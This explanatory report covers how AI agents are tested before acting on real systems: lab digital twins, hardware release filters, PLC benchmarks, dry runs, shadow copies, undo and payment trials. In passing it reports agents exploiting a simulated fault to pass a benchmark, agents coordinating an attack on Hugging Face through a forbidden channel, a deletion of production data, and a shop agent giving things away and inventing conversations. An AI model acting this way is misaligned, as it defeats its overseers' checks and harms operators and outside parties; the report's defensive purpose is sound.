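| Release | A command that someone changed after its checks | A mistake that was already there |
| Execution with sensors | A jam, or a device that isn't ready | A fault that no sensor measures |
| Feedback to the twin | A difference between the record and a measurement | A difference that nobody measured |

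A mislabelled bottle is especially hard to catch because every step relies on the same label. If the twin's record wrongly lists the contents as water, the robot takes the right volume from the right place and the record shows a correct transfer. Someone would have to measure the liquid itself to find the mistake.

Some robot makers also supply simulators, which run a script through the robot's software without moving anything. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier work, including a study by Inagaki and colleagues, in which such simulators caught syntax errors but scripts still failed on the physical robot.

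### When the liquid does not follow the record

Google's VERID adds the missing liquid tracking. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that records the volume in every well, the supply of pipette tips and the position of each container. Before the real pipetting robot acts, the software runs the agent's commands on a copy of the twin's current state. It refuses commands that would overflow a well, draw air from an empty one or pipette into a plate with its lid on.

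In one experiment the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The row of tips was at least 72.0 mm long and the trough was 71.2 mm, so the software rejected the move and the agent used seven tips instead.

The twin did not detect a much less visible problem in another experiment, where the agent had to dilute four dyes step by step, halving the concentration each time. The measured concentrations fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 per step for three of the dyes, and 1.6 to 1.8 for the fourth. The twin recorded every transfer as moving the intended volume, but the concentrations in the wells were far from what was intended. At a factor of 1.45 per step, a sample would be about 41 times weaker after ten steps, while the twin's record would show it as 1,024 times weaker.

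The agent suspected poor mixing. A person watching a side-view video of the plate found the full explanation. The tips were at the very bottom of each well, where dense dye had collected, and some were partly blocked because they were pressed against the floor. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and mixed the liquid up and down, the factor improved to between 1.92 and 1.99.

Mixing with seven tips instead of eight exposed another error. When the agent measured the dyes, the eighth channel of the pipetting robot read 28% to 47% lower than the others and appeared to be faulty. The agent repeated the mixing, leaving out the first tip instead of the eighth, and the low reading moved to the first channel. The tip that had stayed dry was delivering the right amount. The other seven had picked up a coating of concentrated dye while mixing the dye in the trough, which washed off into the wells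 and added about 4.9 microlitres to an intended 12. If the trough had been a millimetre longer, all eight tips would have gone in and no channel would have stood out, though a mismatch between dilution levels would still have been a sign of the problem.

These experiments used food dye and water, and Delley and colleagues do not report how often a protocol that passed in the twin went wrong on the real equipment. The experiments do show the kind of error the twin can miss. The agent found both problems because it knew that each dilution should halve the concentration and that eight identical channels should agree. An agent testing a new drug would have no known result to compare against, and could report the effect of an error like the dye on the tips as a discovery. It makes sense to run a cheap experiment with a known result on the same equipment first.

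What the agents learn from such errors goes into written notes that help later agents avoid the same errors. But the twin would presumably still pass the original dilution protocol unless someone also added a rule about tip height.

A more immediate benefit of keeping the twin's record after a fault is that the agent can resume where it stopped. When communication failed partway through the fourth dye, the agent continued without repeating the first three, which would have wasted samples. This depends on the record being right at the moment of the fault. If a robot stopped halfway through a transfer that the twin listed as complete, it would continue as if the transfer had finished.

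### Releasing exactly what passed

A twin is easier to trust when it accepts the same commands as the real laboratory, but this also makes it easier to send a test to the real machines by mistake. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory where the simulated and real devices have identical interfaces, and only the address the agent uses determines which device acts. The PocketOS agent showed that confusing a copy with the original can cause serious harm. A separate step that releases commands to the real machines can prevent such mistakes, provided the agent cannot bypass it.

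Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, built such a step for a trapped-ion experiment at Duke University, in which electric fields hold single charged atoms in place while lasers cool and measure them. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 writes the control scripts, but its calls reach the hardware only with a release token, a digital permit for one call with exactly those contents. The filter issues a token in four steps:

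1. It searches the script for forbidden operations, such as commands to the host computer.
2. It runs the script on simulated devices and records every frequency, voltage and pulse.
3. It compares each one with the limits that the operator has set for that device.
4. It issues the token if everything is within limits, and blocks the script if anything exceeds them.

The call waits for a person if the script uses a device for which the operator has set no limits, or if the simulation is inconclusive. Actions that could permanently damage the hardware always need a token from a person. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms, which is safer than relying on any check.

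The agent used this system to build a complete set of calibration routines on the real experiment. The filter also approved all 631 scripts from a set of realistic calibrations, so it does not seem to block ordinary work, but this test did not measure how many harmful scripts it would stop. Scripts that asked for values beyond the limits failed as intended, but Wang and colleagues found gaps when they deliberately tried to get around the filter.

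The simulation can miss a command even when nobody is attacking, because its light detector always returns a count of zero, as if the ion were dark. If a script raised the laser power whenever the detector registered a bright ion, the simulation would never reach that command. The filter rejects scripts in which it detects such a condition, but the same condition can be written in ways it doesn't detect. The calibrations avoided the problem because they fixed every hardware operation before reading any measurement, which an agent can't do if it has to react to a sample while handling it.

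A token also covers only the contents of a command, not the state of the laboratory. The filter keeps a record of scripts that have passed and does not simulate an identical script again, so an operator who tightens the limits has to cancel the old approvals by hand. Delley and colleagues' software is better in this respect because it checks the commands again, against the current state of the twin, when the agent sends them to the robot. An operator would want both checks for an irreversible action.

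Bai and colleagues combined several of these checks in one experiment. Their agents built the twin from photographs, model numbers and the devices' software interfaces, then corrected each machine's position using a camera on the robot's wrist. To make quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals, an agent wrote a 236-command protocol for an Opentrons pipetting robot and ran it in the manufacturer's simulator. The simulator matched the robot's software version, which was sensible because a script written for one version may not work on another.

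The agent then recorded the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The software between the agent and the robot refused any file with a different hash. During the run the agent sent one command at a time, recorded the device's state before each, and confirmed afterwards that nothing was still moving. An arm then carried the plate through 19 stages of transfer, sealing and loading into a reader, which monitored the reaction for eight hours. A person had supplied the initial information and approved the plan.

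The twin was accurate enough to plan how the arm moved around the room. Gripping a plate and sliding it into a slot required millimetre precision, so the agent had to refine those movements on the real robot using cameras and force sensors. A pass in the twin was therefore the weakest evidence for the movements most likely to break something. Once a movement worked repeatedly, the agent saved it as a fixed script. Those repeated successes on the real robot are better evidence for later runs than the simulation was. The quantum-dot synthesis shows that the chain of checks can work, but it was a single experiment, so it doesn't establish a success rate.

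### Scoring code at a beamline

Operators can also use a twin to compare agents before choosing one. For *EnvTrace*, van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues (2025) copied the control system of a beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory. A beamline is an experimental station that uses intense X-rays to study materials. Time on one is scarce, and a wrong motor movement can damage expensive equipment.

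They run a model's code and a correct reference program in the twin and record every change to a motor position, a temperature or another setting, with the time it happened. Software lines up the two records and calculates a score from 0 to 1. If the task doesn't involve temperature, the formula is:

score = 0.8 × (share of changes that match) + 0.2 × (timing score)

When temperature matters, the weights are 0.6 for matching changes, 0.2 for timing and 0.2 for how closely the temperature follows the reference. Scoring this way is better than comparing the text of the programs, because a program that moves a motor to +10 looks almost the same as one that moves it to −10, and programs that look quite different can do the same thing.

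Van der Vleuten and colleagues tested more than 30 models and found that many of the best approached human performance at writing control code quickly. But when a mistake can damage equipment, an average score can hide a single serious error. A program that makes nine of ten changes correctly, with perfect timing, but drives a motor into the detector on the tenth scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92. The team also reports a strict pass-or-fail measure, which is more useful for deciding whether to run a program.

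This twin tracks motor positions but produces no detector images and doesn't model exactly how a sample heats up. It also accepts but ignores commands to devices considered unimportant. That keeps ordinary programs running, but a harmful command to one of those devices would have no effect in the test. The trapped-ion filter is safer here because it blocks any unknown device.

### Industrial controllers

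A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a computer that runs equipment such as a conveyor, pump or press. It repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs for as long as the plant operates. Li and colleagues point out that when nobody is allowed to test an agent's program on the plant, testers can use a model of the equipment instead.

In *SemaPLC* (2026), Tu, Wang and colleagues had seven language models write control logic for 65 sections of industrial plants. They gave each program two behaviour scores. For the static score, they searched its text for required names, function calls and numbers. For the dynamic score, they ran it in live controller software with no physical plant connected, and compared its outputs with those of a hidden reference program in up to six situations.

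| Method | Static score | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| AutoPLC | 74.0 | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 71.7 | 30.3 |
| SemaPLC | 81.6 | 52.2 |

The three older methods were within four points of each other on the static score, and the highest-scoring of them did worst when its programs ran. SemaPLC led by six points on the static score and by 21 on the dynamic one. Its lead was much smaller with the strongest model, GPT-5.5, which scored 65.4 with SemaPLC and 63.6 with Agents4PLC.

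SemaPLC makes the agent review the requirements, compile the program and run it with test inputs. When Tu and colleagues added these steps one at a time with one of the models, the dynamic score rose from 23.1 to 30.3, then 43.7, then 54.1. The share of checks that found a wrong output value also rose, from 2.1% to 24.4%, because many of the earlier programs had never run or had produced no output to check.

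In a refinery example, the program had to set a value to 500 when flow was low and to 2500 when a sensor failed. One draft compiled without errors but used 2500 in both cases, and the agent found the mistake only by running the program with a low flow. After any edit, SemaPLC discards all earlier results and repeats the checks, because results apply only to the version tested, just as a release token covers only one version of a command.

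Mathematical proof can check a controller against every possible input. In a separate sample, however, the team's proof software neither proved nor disproved any of the 174 requirements for programs with timers. Most of these involved patterns it did not support or could not translate. Many physical failures begin with timing, so operators can't assume that proof will replace running the program.

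Forcing a controller's inputs does not show how the equipment responds. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects the controller to a simulated plant, so each output moves a device and the device's new state changes the next sensor reading. A program might close a gripper, wait a fixed time and then raise the lift. If the gripper is slower than expected, the lift goes up without the part, even though the program sent every command in the right order.

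The benchmark has 100 tasks, which make 473 test cases when combined with different conditions. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of both the easy and the medium cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. It also broke a safety rule in 65% of the hard cases that involved controlling movement and 32% of those that involved handling materials. A developer who tested only jobs running on their own would have had little warning of these failures.

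Kim and colleagues also looked at programs that had passed a basic check of their format and their inputs and outputs. For the five more recent models, between 31% and 50% of the accepted cases then failed the task or broke a safety rule in the simulated plant, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. Because the check was weak, these rates don't show how often programs that pass in a good twin would later fail or break a safety rule.

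More elaborate checks can fail when they contain the same mistake as the program. In one case, Agents4PLC wrote a program to hand over a part, along with requirements for checking the program. Both required the receiver to confirm getting the part before the machine released it. The receiver couldn't confirm until the machine released the part, so the program passed its checks and then waited forever.

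The benchmark also tested an adapted version of SemaPLC, which did worse than GPT-5.5 alone on the hard tasks. Its success rate was 12.5% for movement and 9.8% for materials, compared with 22.9% and 28.7% for GPT-5.5. The adaptation and its limited budget may explain part of the gap. Even so, a method's lead on one set of tests is poor evidence that it will make a different plant safer. The simulated plant also leaves out contact forces, so a program that passed could still fail if a real part slips or bends.

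Keeping a digital twin accurate also takes continuing work. In a University of Stuttgart dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) lists the need for precise digital models among the main limits of such systems, along with the continued need for people to intervene when safety is at stake.

### Proposals still waiting for hardware tests

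*Safe-SDL*, a February 2026 proposal for laboratories run by AI, combines many of these safeguards into one sequence. The agent requests a change, the system locks the equipment and records its state, the twin simulates the whole operation, and software checks the result against operating limits. The real devices act only after these steps. Sensors confirm the outcome before the system releases the equipment for other work.

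A further safeguard acts while the equipment is running. A control barrier function, h, measures how far the system is from a limit. It is positive in the safe region and zero at the limit, and the controller must always satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive number that sets how quickly the system may approach the limit. For a vessel that must stay below 100 °C, h = 100 − T. If only the heater affects the temperature and γ is 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 2 °C per minute at 80 °C and 0.1 °C per minute at 99 °C. If the agent's command meets this condition, the controller lets it through. Otherwise, the controller changes the command just enough to meet the condition.

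The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the vessel and enough control over its temperature. If an unexpected reaction heats the vessel by 3 °C per minute and there is no cooling, the temperature will pass the limit even with the heater off. Unexpected chemistry can therefore make this safeguard fail in the same way as the twin.

*Safe-SDL* illustrates the sequence with an agent that plans to add a catalyst all at once. The twin predicts a spike to 300 °C, the system rejects the plan, and the agent instead adds the catalyst in drops over 30 minutes. The example includes no data from a run, so it isn't evidence that the idea works. In October, some of the same researchers described the safety system as proposed and wrote that systematic tests on hardware "remain to be completed" (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*). They have built only an initial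 version of the control software.

Other teams have used several of the individual parts on real equipment:

| Safeguard | Use on hardware |
|---|---|
| Simulation before execution | Hsu and colleagues, Delley and colleagues and Bai and colleagues used it before real experiments |
| Fixed limits for each device | Wang and colleagues used them on a trapped-ion experiment |
| Approval tied to an exact command or file | Wang and colleagues used tokens, and Bai and colleagues used a hash |
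| Checks of device state around each command | Bai and colleagues used them for 236 pipetting commands |
| Control barrier functions | *Safe-SDL* gives the theory but no laboratory trial of its own |
| The complete *Safe-SDL* sequence | Not yet tested systematically |

The first four rows show that the safeguards can operate in a working laboratory, but not how many accidents they prevent, because the teams mostly report experiments that went well. Zhang, Wu and colleagues propose a benchmark that would introduce faults deliberately and count safety violations and recoveries. A laboratory could start with simpler faults, such as coloured water in the wrong bottle or a plate left where the twin's record shows an empty space, and count how many each step catches.

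## Dry runs and delayed commits on live computer systems

A laboratory has to build its digital twin and keep it calibrated. Many computer systems can preview a change without one, because the software that would carry out a command can also work out the result and then not save it. But people use "dry run" for anything from an agent's own account of its plan to real execution in a copy of the system. From least to most faithful, the main forms are:

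| Form | What it predicts | Who or what predicts it | State it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | What the agent expects to happen | The agent's model | Whatever the agent last read or assumed |
| Static check | Whether the command is valid as written | A separate program | The installed tools and current files |
| System preview | Which records would change, and how | The software that would make the change | The system's records at the time of the preview |
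| Shadow execution | What the commands do to files and data | The commands themselves, run for real | A copy of the real files, plus the agent's own changes |

### Descriptions and static checks

An agent's description is the least reliable form, because a model that has misunderstood the system will describe the result it wrongly expects. For example, the PocketOS agent would presumably have described its deletion as a change to staging. Asking the agent how confident it is doesn't help much. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed changes to simulated infrastructure whose true state sometimes differed from what the models had seen. Their stated confidence was in the top tenth of the scale for 87% of proposals. It separated safe proposals from unsafe ones little better than chance, because the models couldn't see the differences and so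 didn't adjust their confidence for them.

A static check examines a command without running it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, September 2026) tested one on 9,930 shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) for 482 tools. A fifth were valid. The rest had broken syntax, named a nonexistent program, or used an option the program didn't have. The check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

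Checking the syntax and looking for the program caught half of the errors with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from another check, which compared options with the program's help text but had missed some real options when extracting them. Althoubi lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.0% by letting one ambiguous type of option through. Detection didn't fall, but the test contained no invalid options of that type, so it couldn't show what the change would miss.

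A competent agent would write far fewer invalid commands than this test contained. If 200 out of 10,000 commands were invalid, the original checker would catch about 192 of them but also flag 980 valid ones. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when its syntax is broken or its program is missing, and just warning about a suspicious option. Many of the blocked commands would have failed harmlessly anyway. The check doesn't cover intent, so a correctly written command to delete the wrong database would pass.

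Althoubi's second experiment dealt with mistakes that produce no error message. It applied 640 edits to 224 Python files, some of which had changed slightly since the edit was written. When the file had shifted by one line, edits addressed by line number corrupted it in 99.1% of cases. Edits that quoted the exact code to replace never changed the wrong place. If the quoted code was no longer there, the edit failed and the agent could try again. Only 17.6% of these edits succeeded on the altered files, but a failed edit is easy to repair. The quoted code also records the state that the agent expected to find.

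### Previews from the system itself

HashiCorp's Terraform creates and changes cloud servers, networks and databases according to a written configuration. Its plan command compares the configuration with what exists and lists everything it would create, change or destroy. HashiCorp's tutorial explains that an operator can save the plan to a file, review it and apply it later. The plan shows some values, such as the identifier of a new resource, only as "known after apply". If the agent's next step depends on that identifier, the operator can't fully preview that step until after applying the plan.

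Kubernetes, which runs programs across large groups of machines, has a server-side dry run. The real server fills in missing settings, validates the request and applies its usual rules, then returns the result without storing it, as Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes. Some of these rules run in add-on programs that could make changes of their own, so the design document, Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, requires the server to reject any dry run involving an add-on that doesn't support dry runs. This is a sensible default, but it relies on developers to declare their add-ons' effects correctly.

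Even this preview covers only the server's records. According to the documentation for Knative, which runs on top of Kubernetes, a dry run doesn't start any programs or contact external systems. A request to run a program that crashes on start-up would therefore pass.

### When the system changes after approval

A preview that was correct when someone approved it can be wrong by the time the agent acts. Suppose an agent is set to delete an old data file. The system keeps a record of the file, with a version number that goes up whenever the record changes.

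| Time | Event | Version | Jobs using the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The preview shows that the deletion affects no jobs | 17 | 0 |
| 10:05 | A person approves the deletion | 17 | 0 |
| 10:10 | A colleague sets up a job that needs the file | 18 | 1 |
| 10:15 | The agent sends the deletion | 18 | 1 |

Without a further check, the system deletes the file and the colleague's job fails. The operator can prevent this by tying the approval to the recorded state, so that it permits the deletion only while the record is at version 17. At 10:15 the system finds version 18 and blocks the deletion. The agent then has to request a new preview, which shows the job.

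The system must compare the versions and delete the file in a single operation. If a program checks first and then sends a separate deletion, the record can still change between the two. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested this in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with 16 kinds of operation. They deliberately made changes in the gap, some harmful and some harmless:

| Check | Unsafe writes, as a share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
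|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| This record's version has not changed | 0% | 80% |
| The stated safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

The 45.5% figure comes from the test design, in which five of the eleven conditions contained a harmful change. When other programs made changes at random times, a separate check just before the write allowed at most 0.2% unsafe writes. That may be good enough for a reversible action, but there is little reason to accept the remaining risk for an irreversible one when the database can eliminate the gap between the check and the write.

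The method in the last row of the table seems best, provided its conditions cover everything that matters. Zheng, Long and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval, and the condition check missed all five. The version check caught three and missed the other two because those changes were in different records.

One hazard that both checks missed was a new job that used the file. The job was recorded in a separate table, so the file's own record stayed at the same version and the deletion went ahead. Adding a search for such jobs helped when the job was already in the table, but the system still deleted the file in all 100 trials where adding the job overlapped with the deletion. The team fixed this by making both operations lock the file's record, so that only one could run at a time. This raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31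 milliseconds.

For an irreversible action, an operator should usually start with the version check, because a needless refusal only requires another preview and approval. On a busy system, though, the check can block too much work. In one test with 16 programs making mostly harmless changes, agents safely completed 33.5% of attempts with the version check and 77.8% with the condition check.

The runtime, the software that runs the agent, should also store the version number instead of relying on the model to repeat it. When Zheng, Long and colleagues used the number the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version. When the runtime stored the number, the same test produced no unsafe writes.

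The information an agent receives after a refusal also affects whether it retries the unsafe action. When the agent learned only that the version had changed, and received a possibly outdated copy of the record, it retried 48.2% of the time. When it learned which condition had failed and the current value, it retried 1.6% of the time. These were small models, so the rates may differ for stronger ones, but a specific error message takes almost no effort to provide.

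Terraform ties each saved plan to a specific record in a similar way. The plan contains the serial number of the record it came from, and Terraform will not apply the plan if the latest record has a different number, as the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains. Another thread, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, notes that this can happen even when nothing meaningful has changed.

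The serial number tracks Terraform's own record, not the cloud service. In an example on a HashiCorp support page, the number of processors for a computing service changed from 0 to 2 outside Terraform, which detected the change at its next plan. If someone made such a change after the operator had saved a plan, the serial number could still match. A planned irreversible action therefore needs a new check of the real resource as well as a matching serial number.

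### Running the task in a shadow copy

A preview of one command may not reveal a problem that only appears over several. An agent investigating an outage might read a log containing a password, summarise it and prepare a message to colleagues. Each step looks ordinary, but together they could leak the password. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, published in June, describe a system that runs the whole task before releasing its results:

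1. The agent edits files and runs commands in a shadow copy, where it can read its own changes but nobody else can see them.
2. Messages and other outward actions go into a queue called an outbox.
3. The software tracks which results came from which sources, so a summary of a secret log still counts as secret.
4. When the task is finished, the software checks all the changes and messages together.
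5. If they pass, it copies the file changes to the real workspace and releases the messages. Otherwise, it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

This delayed commit is more accurate than a preview because the commands actually run. In one test, a helper command with a routine-looking name added data to a file that controls remote access to the computer. The change appeared in the shadow copy, and Cordon blocked it.

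Cordon's developers tested 45 risky workflows, and an unprotected agent caused a policy violation in each. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 violations, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. This is good evidence that checking a task as a whole can catch violations that checking each call misses. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar risks, because the developers built the workflows around five types of risk that Cordon's rules address. They also compared Cordon with their own adaptations of existing defences, not with the commercial products.

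Cordon didn't seem to hurt the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. The agent's score went from 87.5% to 90.0% on a subset of one benchmark and stayed at 100% on a subset of another. On the risky workflows, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved everything. The reported times imply that approvals took only about 12 seconds per workflow, and a busy reviewer would probably take longer.

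Holding back outward actions also limits what the agent can do next. If it asks a supplier a question, it can't get an answer while the question is still in the outbox. A shadow copy therefore works best when the outward actions come at the end of the task. If they come earlier, the operator has to either release some of them before seeing the rest of the work or make up the replies. Cordon also can't guarantee a rollback for tools whose effects it can't observe.

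### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

When an agent has to repair a running cloud service, copying the entire service may be impractical. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, let agents repair the system itself and reverse any attempt that makes it worse. The agents use Kubernetes' dry run where they can, but the main protection comes from measuring the system before and after each attempt:

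severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. STRATUS records the starting state, then lets the agent run up to 20 commands. It keeps the changes if severity is no higher at the end, and otherwise undoes them in reverse order. In one example, a faulty update raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

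With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in a benchmark of simulated cloud failures when it undid each failed repair before retrying. It solved three when it retried without undoing failed repairs, and two when it had only one attempt. The model is old and the sample is small, but the comparison suggests that most of the benefit of retrying came from starting each attempt from the original state.

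STRATUS solved half of the 18 problems on a second benchmark, but this result is less convincing. In eight of the problems, the agents took advantage of a simulated fault that disappeared when they restarted the affected program. A real configuration error would usually remain after a restart.

STRATUS guarantees only that severity is no higher after an attempt than before it. Customers may still be using the service while severity is at 30, and an undo can't recover the orders they failed to place. A repair that corrupts data could also pass if it triggers no alerts.

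The guarantee also depends on every undo working perfectly and on no other agent changing the system during the attempt. STRATUS blocks commands it can't undo and turns a file deletion into a move to backup storage, but its developers acknowledge that application data and outside services can make a perfect undo impossible. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) instead limits agents to a small set of approved repair actions. This prevents some bad repairs from starting but also rules out useful ones that nobody anticipated.

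*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, found that much of the evidence for letting agents undo their own actions comes from code repositories and test systems. An operator should therefore test undo commands on a copy of its own service, including under the kinds of failure that made them go wrong in earlier experiments.

### When an agent repeats an action

An agent restored from a checkpoint has no record of what it did after that checkpoint, so it may repeat those actions. If it emailed a customer just before crashing, for example, the customer may get a second email.

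Payment services often prevent duplicate charges with a unique request key. If a program sends the same payment again with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of charging the customer again. This works for an ordinary program that repeats its request exactly, but a language model may write a different key the second time.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent and a simulated bank that used request keys. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials where the team restored it from a checkpoint, and in none of the ten trials without a restore. The team also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated actions and other side effects in all of them. None of the frameworks guaranteed that each action would take effect only once.

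Recording effects and storing the keys outside the model can prevent most duplicates:

1. Before sending a request, the runtime saves it with a unique key.
2. It sends the request with that key and saves the reply.
3. After a restore, it looks for a saved reply. If there is one, the runtime gives it to the agent and sends nothing.
4. If there is a saved request but no reply, the runtime sends the same request again with the same key, and the service ignores it if the first one went through.

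*Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes a log that works this way for completed actions, while read-only requests go out again as normal. *Mnemosyne* (2026) adds protection by linking each payment to the debt it settles, such as the deposit for one hotel booking. If an agent tries to pay that deposit again with a new key, the system still detects the duplicate.

Email is harder because many email systems don't accept request keys. If the runtime crashes after sending an email but before recording it, resending could create a duplicate, and not resending could leave the customer without the message. Cordon resends only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise leaves the action for review. A tester can check this by stopping the agent immediately after each outward action, restoring it and counting what arrives at the other end. The agent's own log isn't enough because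 it may not include the last action before the crash.

Even without duplicates, restoring an agent's earlier state often won't fix the original mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs and judged that restoring would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

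### What a dry run leaves out

Many outside services offer no preview, so a tester has to use an imitation of the service that returns made-up replies. Even a good preview leaves out how other people will react. It can list every price that an agent is about to change, but not the customers who will place orders before anyone corrects a mistake. If the agent is about to shut down a server, the preview won't show that an engineer might notice and restart it halfway through the agent's work.

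Running an agent in a sandbox is a dry run only while the sandbox is isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 through a message board they weren't supposed to use. Before relying on a sandbox, a tester should try to reach the outside world from inside it and check especially for open network connections, working passwords and files shared with other agents.

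## Testing agents that spend money

A purchase is hard to rehearse because its outcome depends on a seller and a bank that the tester doesn't control. An agent can check the basket and delivery charge before paying, but it can't check whether the seller will send the right product or accept a return if the agent chose the wrong one.

### The stages of a purchase

A card payment goes through several stages, and the options for stopping it shrink along the way:

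| Stage | What happens | How someone can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | The agent picks a product and a seller | The agent or the operator abandons the basket |
| Authorisation | The buyer's bank approves the payment and reserves the money | The seller releases the money, or the reservation expires |
| Capture | The seller claims the reserved money, often when shipping the goods | The seller can sometimes cancel the claim on the same day |
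| Settlement | The banks transfer the money to the seller | Nobody can stop it, so the buyer needs a refund or a chargeback |

A refund only compensates the buyer, who may still lose the delivery fee. In a chargeback, the buyer's bank takes the money back after a dispute, for example over goods that never arrived. This can take weeks, and the seller can contest it. The operator has full control only until the agent submits the payment. Many sellers capture the money immediately, which leaves almost no time to cancel.

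Bank transfers and cryptocurrency payments usually have no separate capture stage and can arrive within minutes. After that, getting the money back mostly depends on the recipient's willingness to return it. The same order might therefore be rated R2 if paid by card but R3 or worse if paid in cryptocurrency.

### What a payment test mode covers

Most payment providers offer a test mode, in which software sends the same requests as in real use and gets the same kinds of reply, but no money moves. Special card numbers trigger an approval, a refusal or a dispute. Test mode is a good way to check that an agent handles a refused card, doesn't pay twice after a timeout and can't exceed its spending limit.

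Payment sandboxes return scripted replies. A test card number that triggers a fraud warning does so every time, while a real bank may block an honest purchase or approve a fraudulent one. The sandbox also doesn't simulate sellers who run out of stock or ignore refund requests. A tester can trigger a dispute notice but can't find out who would win a real dispute.

Some mistakes never reach the payment system. When Anthropic had an agent run a small office shop in 2025, the agent for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. A test mode would not have caught this, because the mistake was in a chat message.

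Simulated markets include sellers, which a payment test mode lacks. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment in which AI agents act for both buyers and businesses. The agents search, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay, using invented customer and business data. A tester can use the environment to study whether a seller can manipulate a buyer's agent. But the sellers are also models, so the test covers only the tricks that a model or the tester comes up with.

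### A simulated vending machine

The best comparison between simulated and real commerce comes from small shops. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them $2 a day. The agent looked up real wholesalers and emailed them, and GPT-4o wrote the replies using real information about each wholesaler. Customers never talked to the agent, and a formula based on the price, the day, the weather and the range of products determined how much they bought. For example, if a product's price elasticity is −1.5, raising its price to 20% above normal cuts sales by 30%.

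Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Some runs went badly, which the averages don't show. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent tried to stock products that hadn't arrived, decided that the business had failed, and then tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee was still being charged.

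The scores also overstate the agents' performance because net worth includes unsold stock at its wholesale price, and a real shop might never sell all of it. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than the original $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, the agent kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from storage.

### The same job with real customers

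Anthropic then worked with Andon Labs, the company that built Vending-Bench, on a real version called Project Vend. In Anthropic's San Francisco office, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop consisting of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Employees could message the agent to request products or complain about prices. Supply was still partly staged, since Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

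The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, employees talked the agent into giving them discounts and free products. The agent also quoted them prices for tungsten cubes without checking its costs, and the biggest drop in the shop's value came from selling cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense because 99% of the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

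Vending-Bench couldn't have revealed this weakness, because its simulated customers follow a formula and can't ask for discounts. It did give some warning of another problem, since agents lost track of their situation in some simulated runs. Much the same happened in the real trial, when the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and later said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

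Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before making an offer. It still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase. Losing weeks became rare, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the required procedures one of the most useful changes, but the models and tools changed too, so the trial can't show how much each change helped.

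Adding a second agent as chief executive was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. Both agents used the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. An operator who wants a second check on spending should use a person or a fixed rule.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines run by agents using six models. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested a machine persuaded its agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

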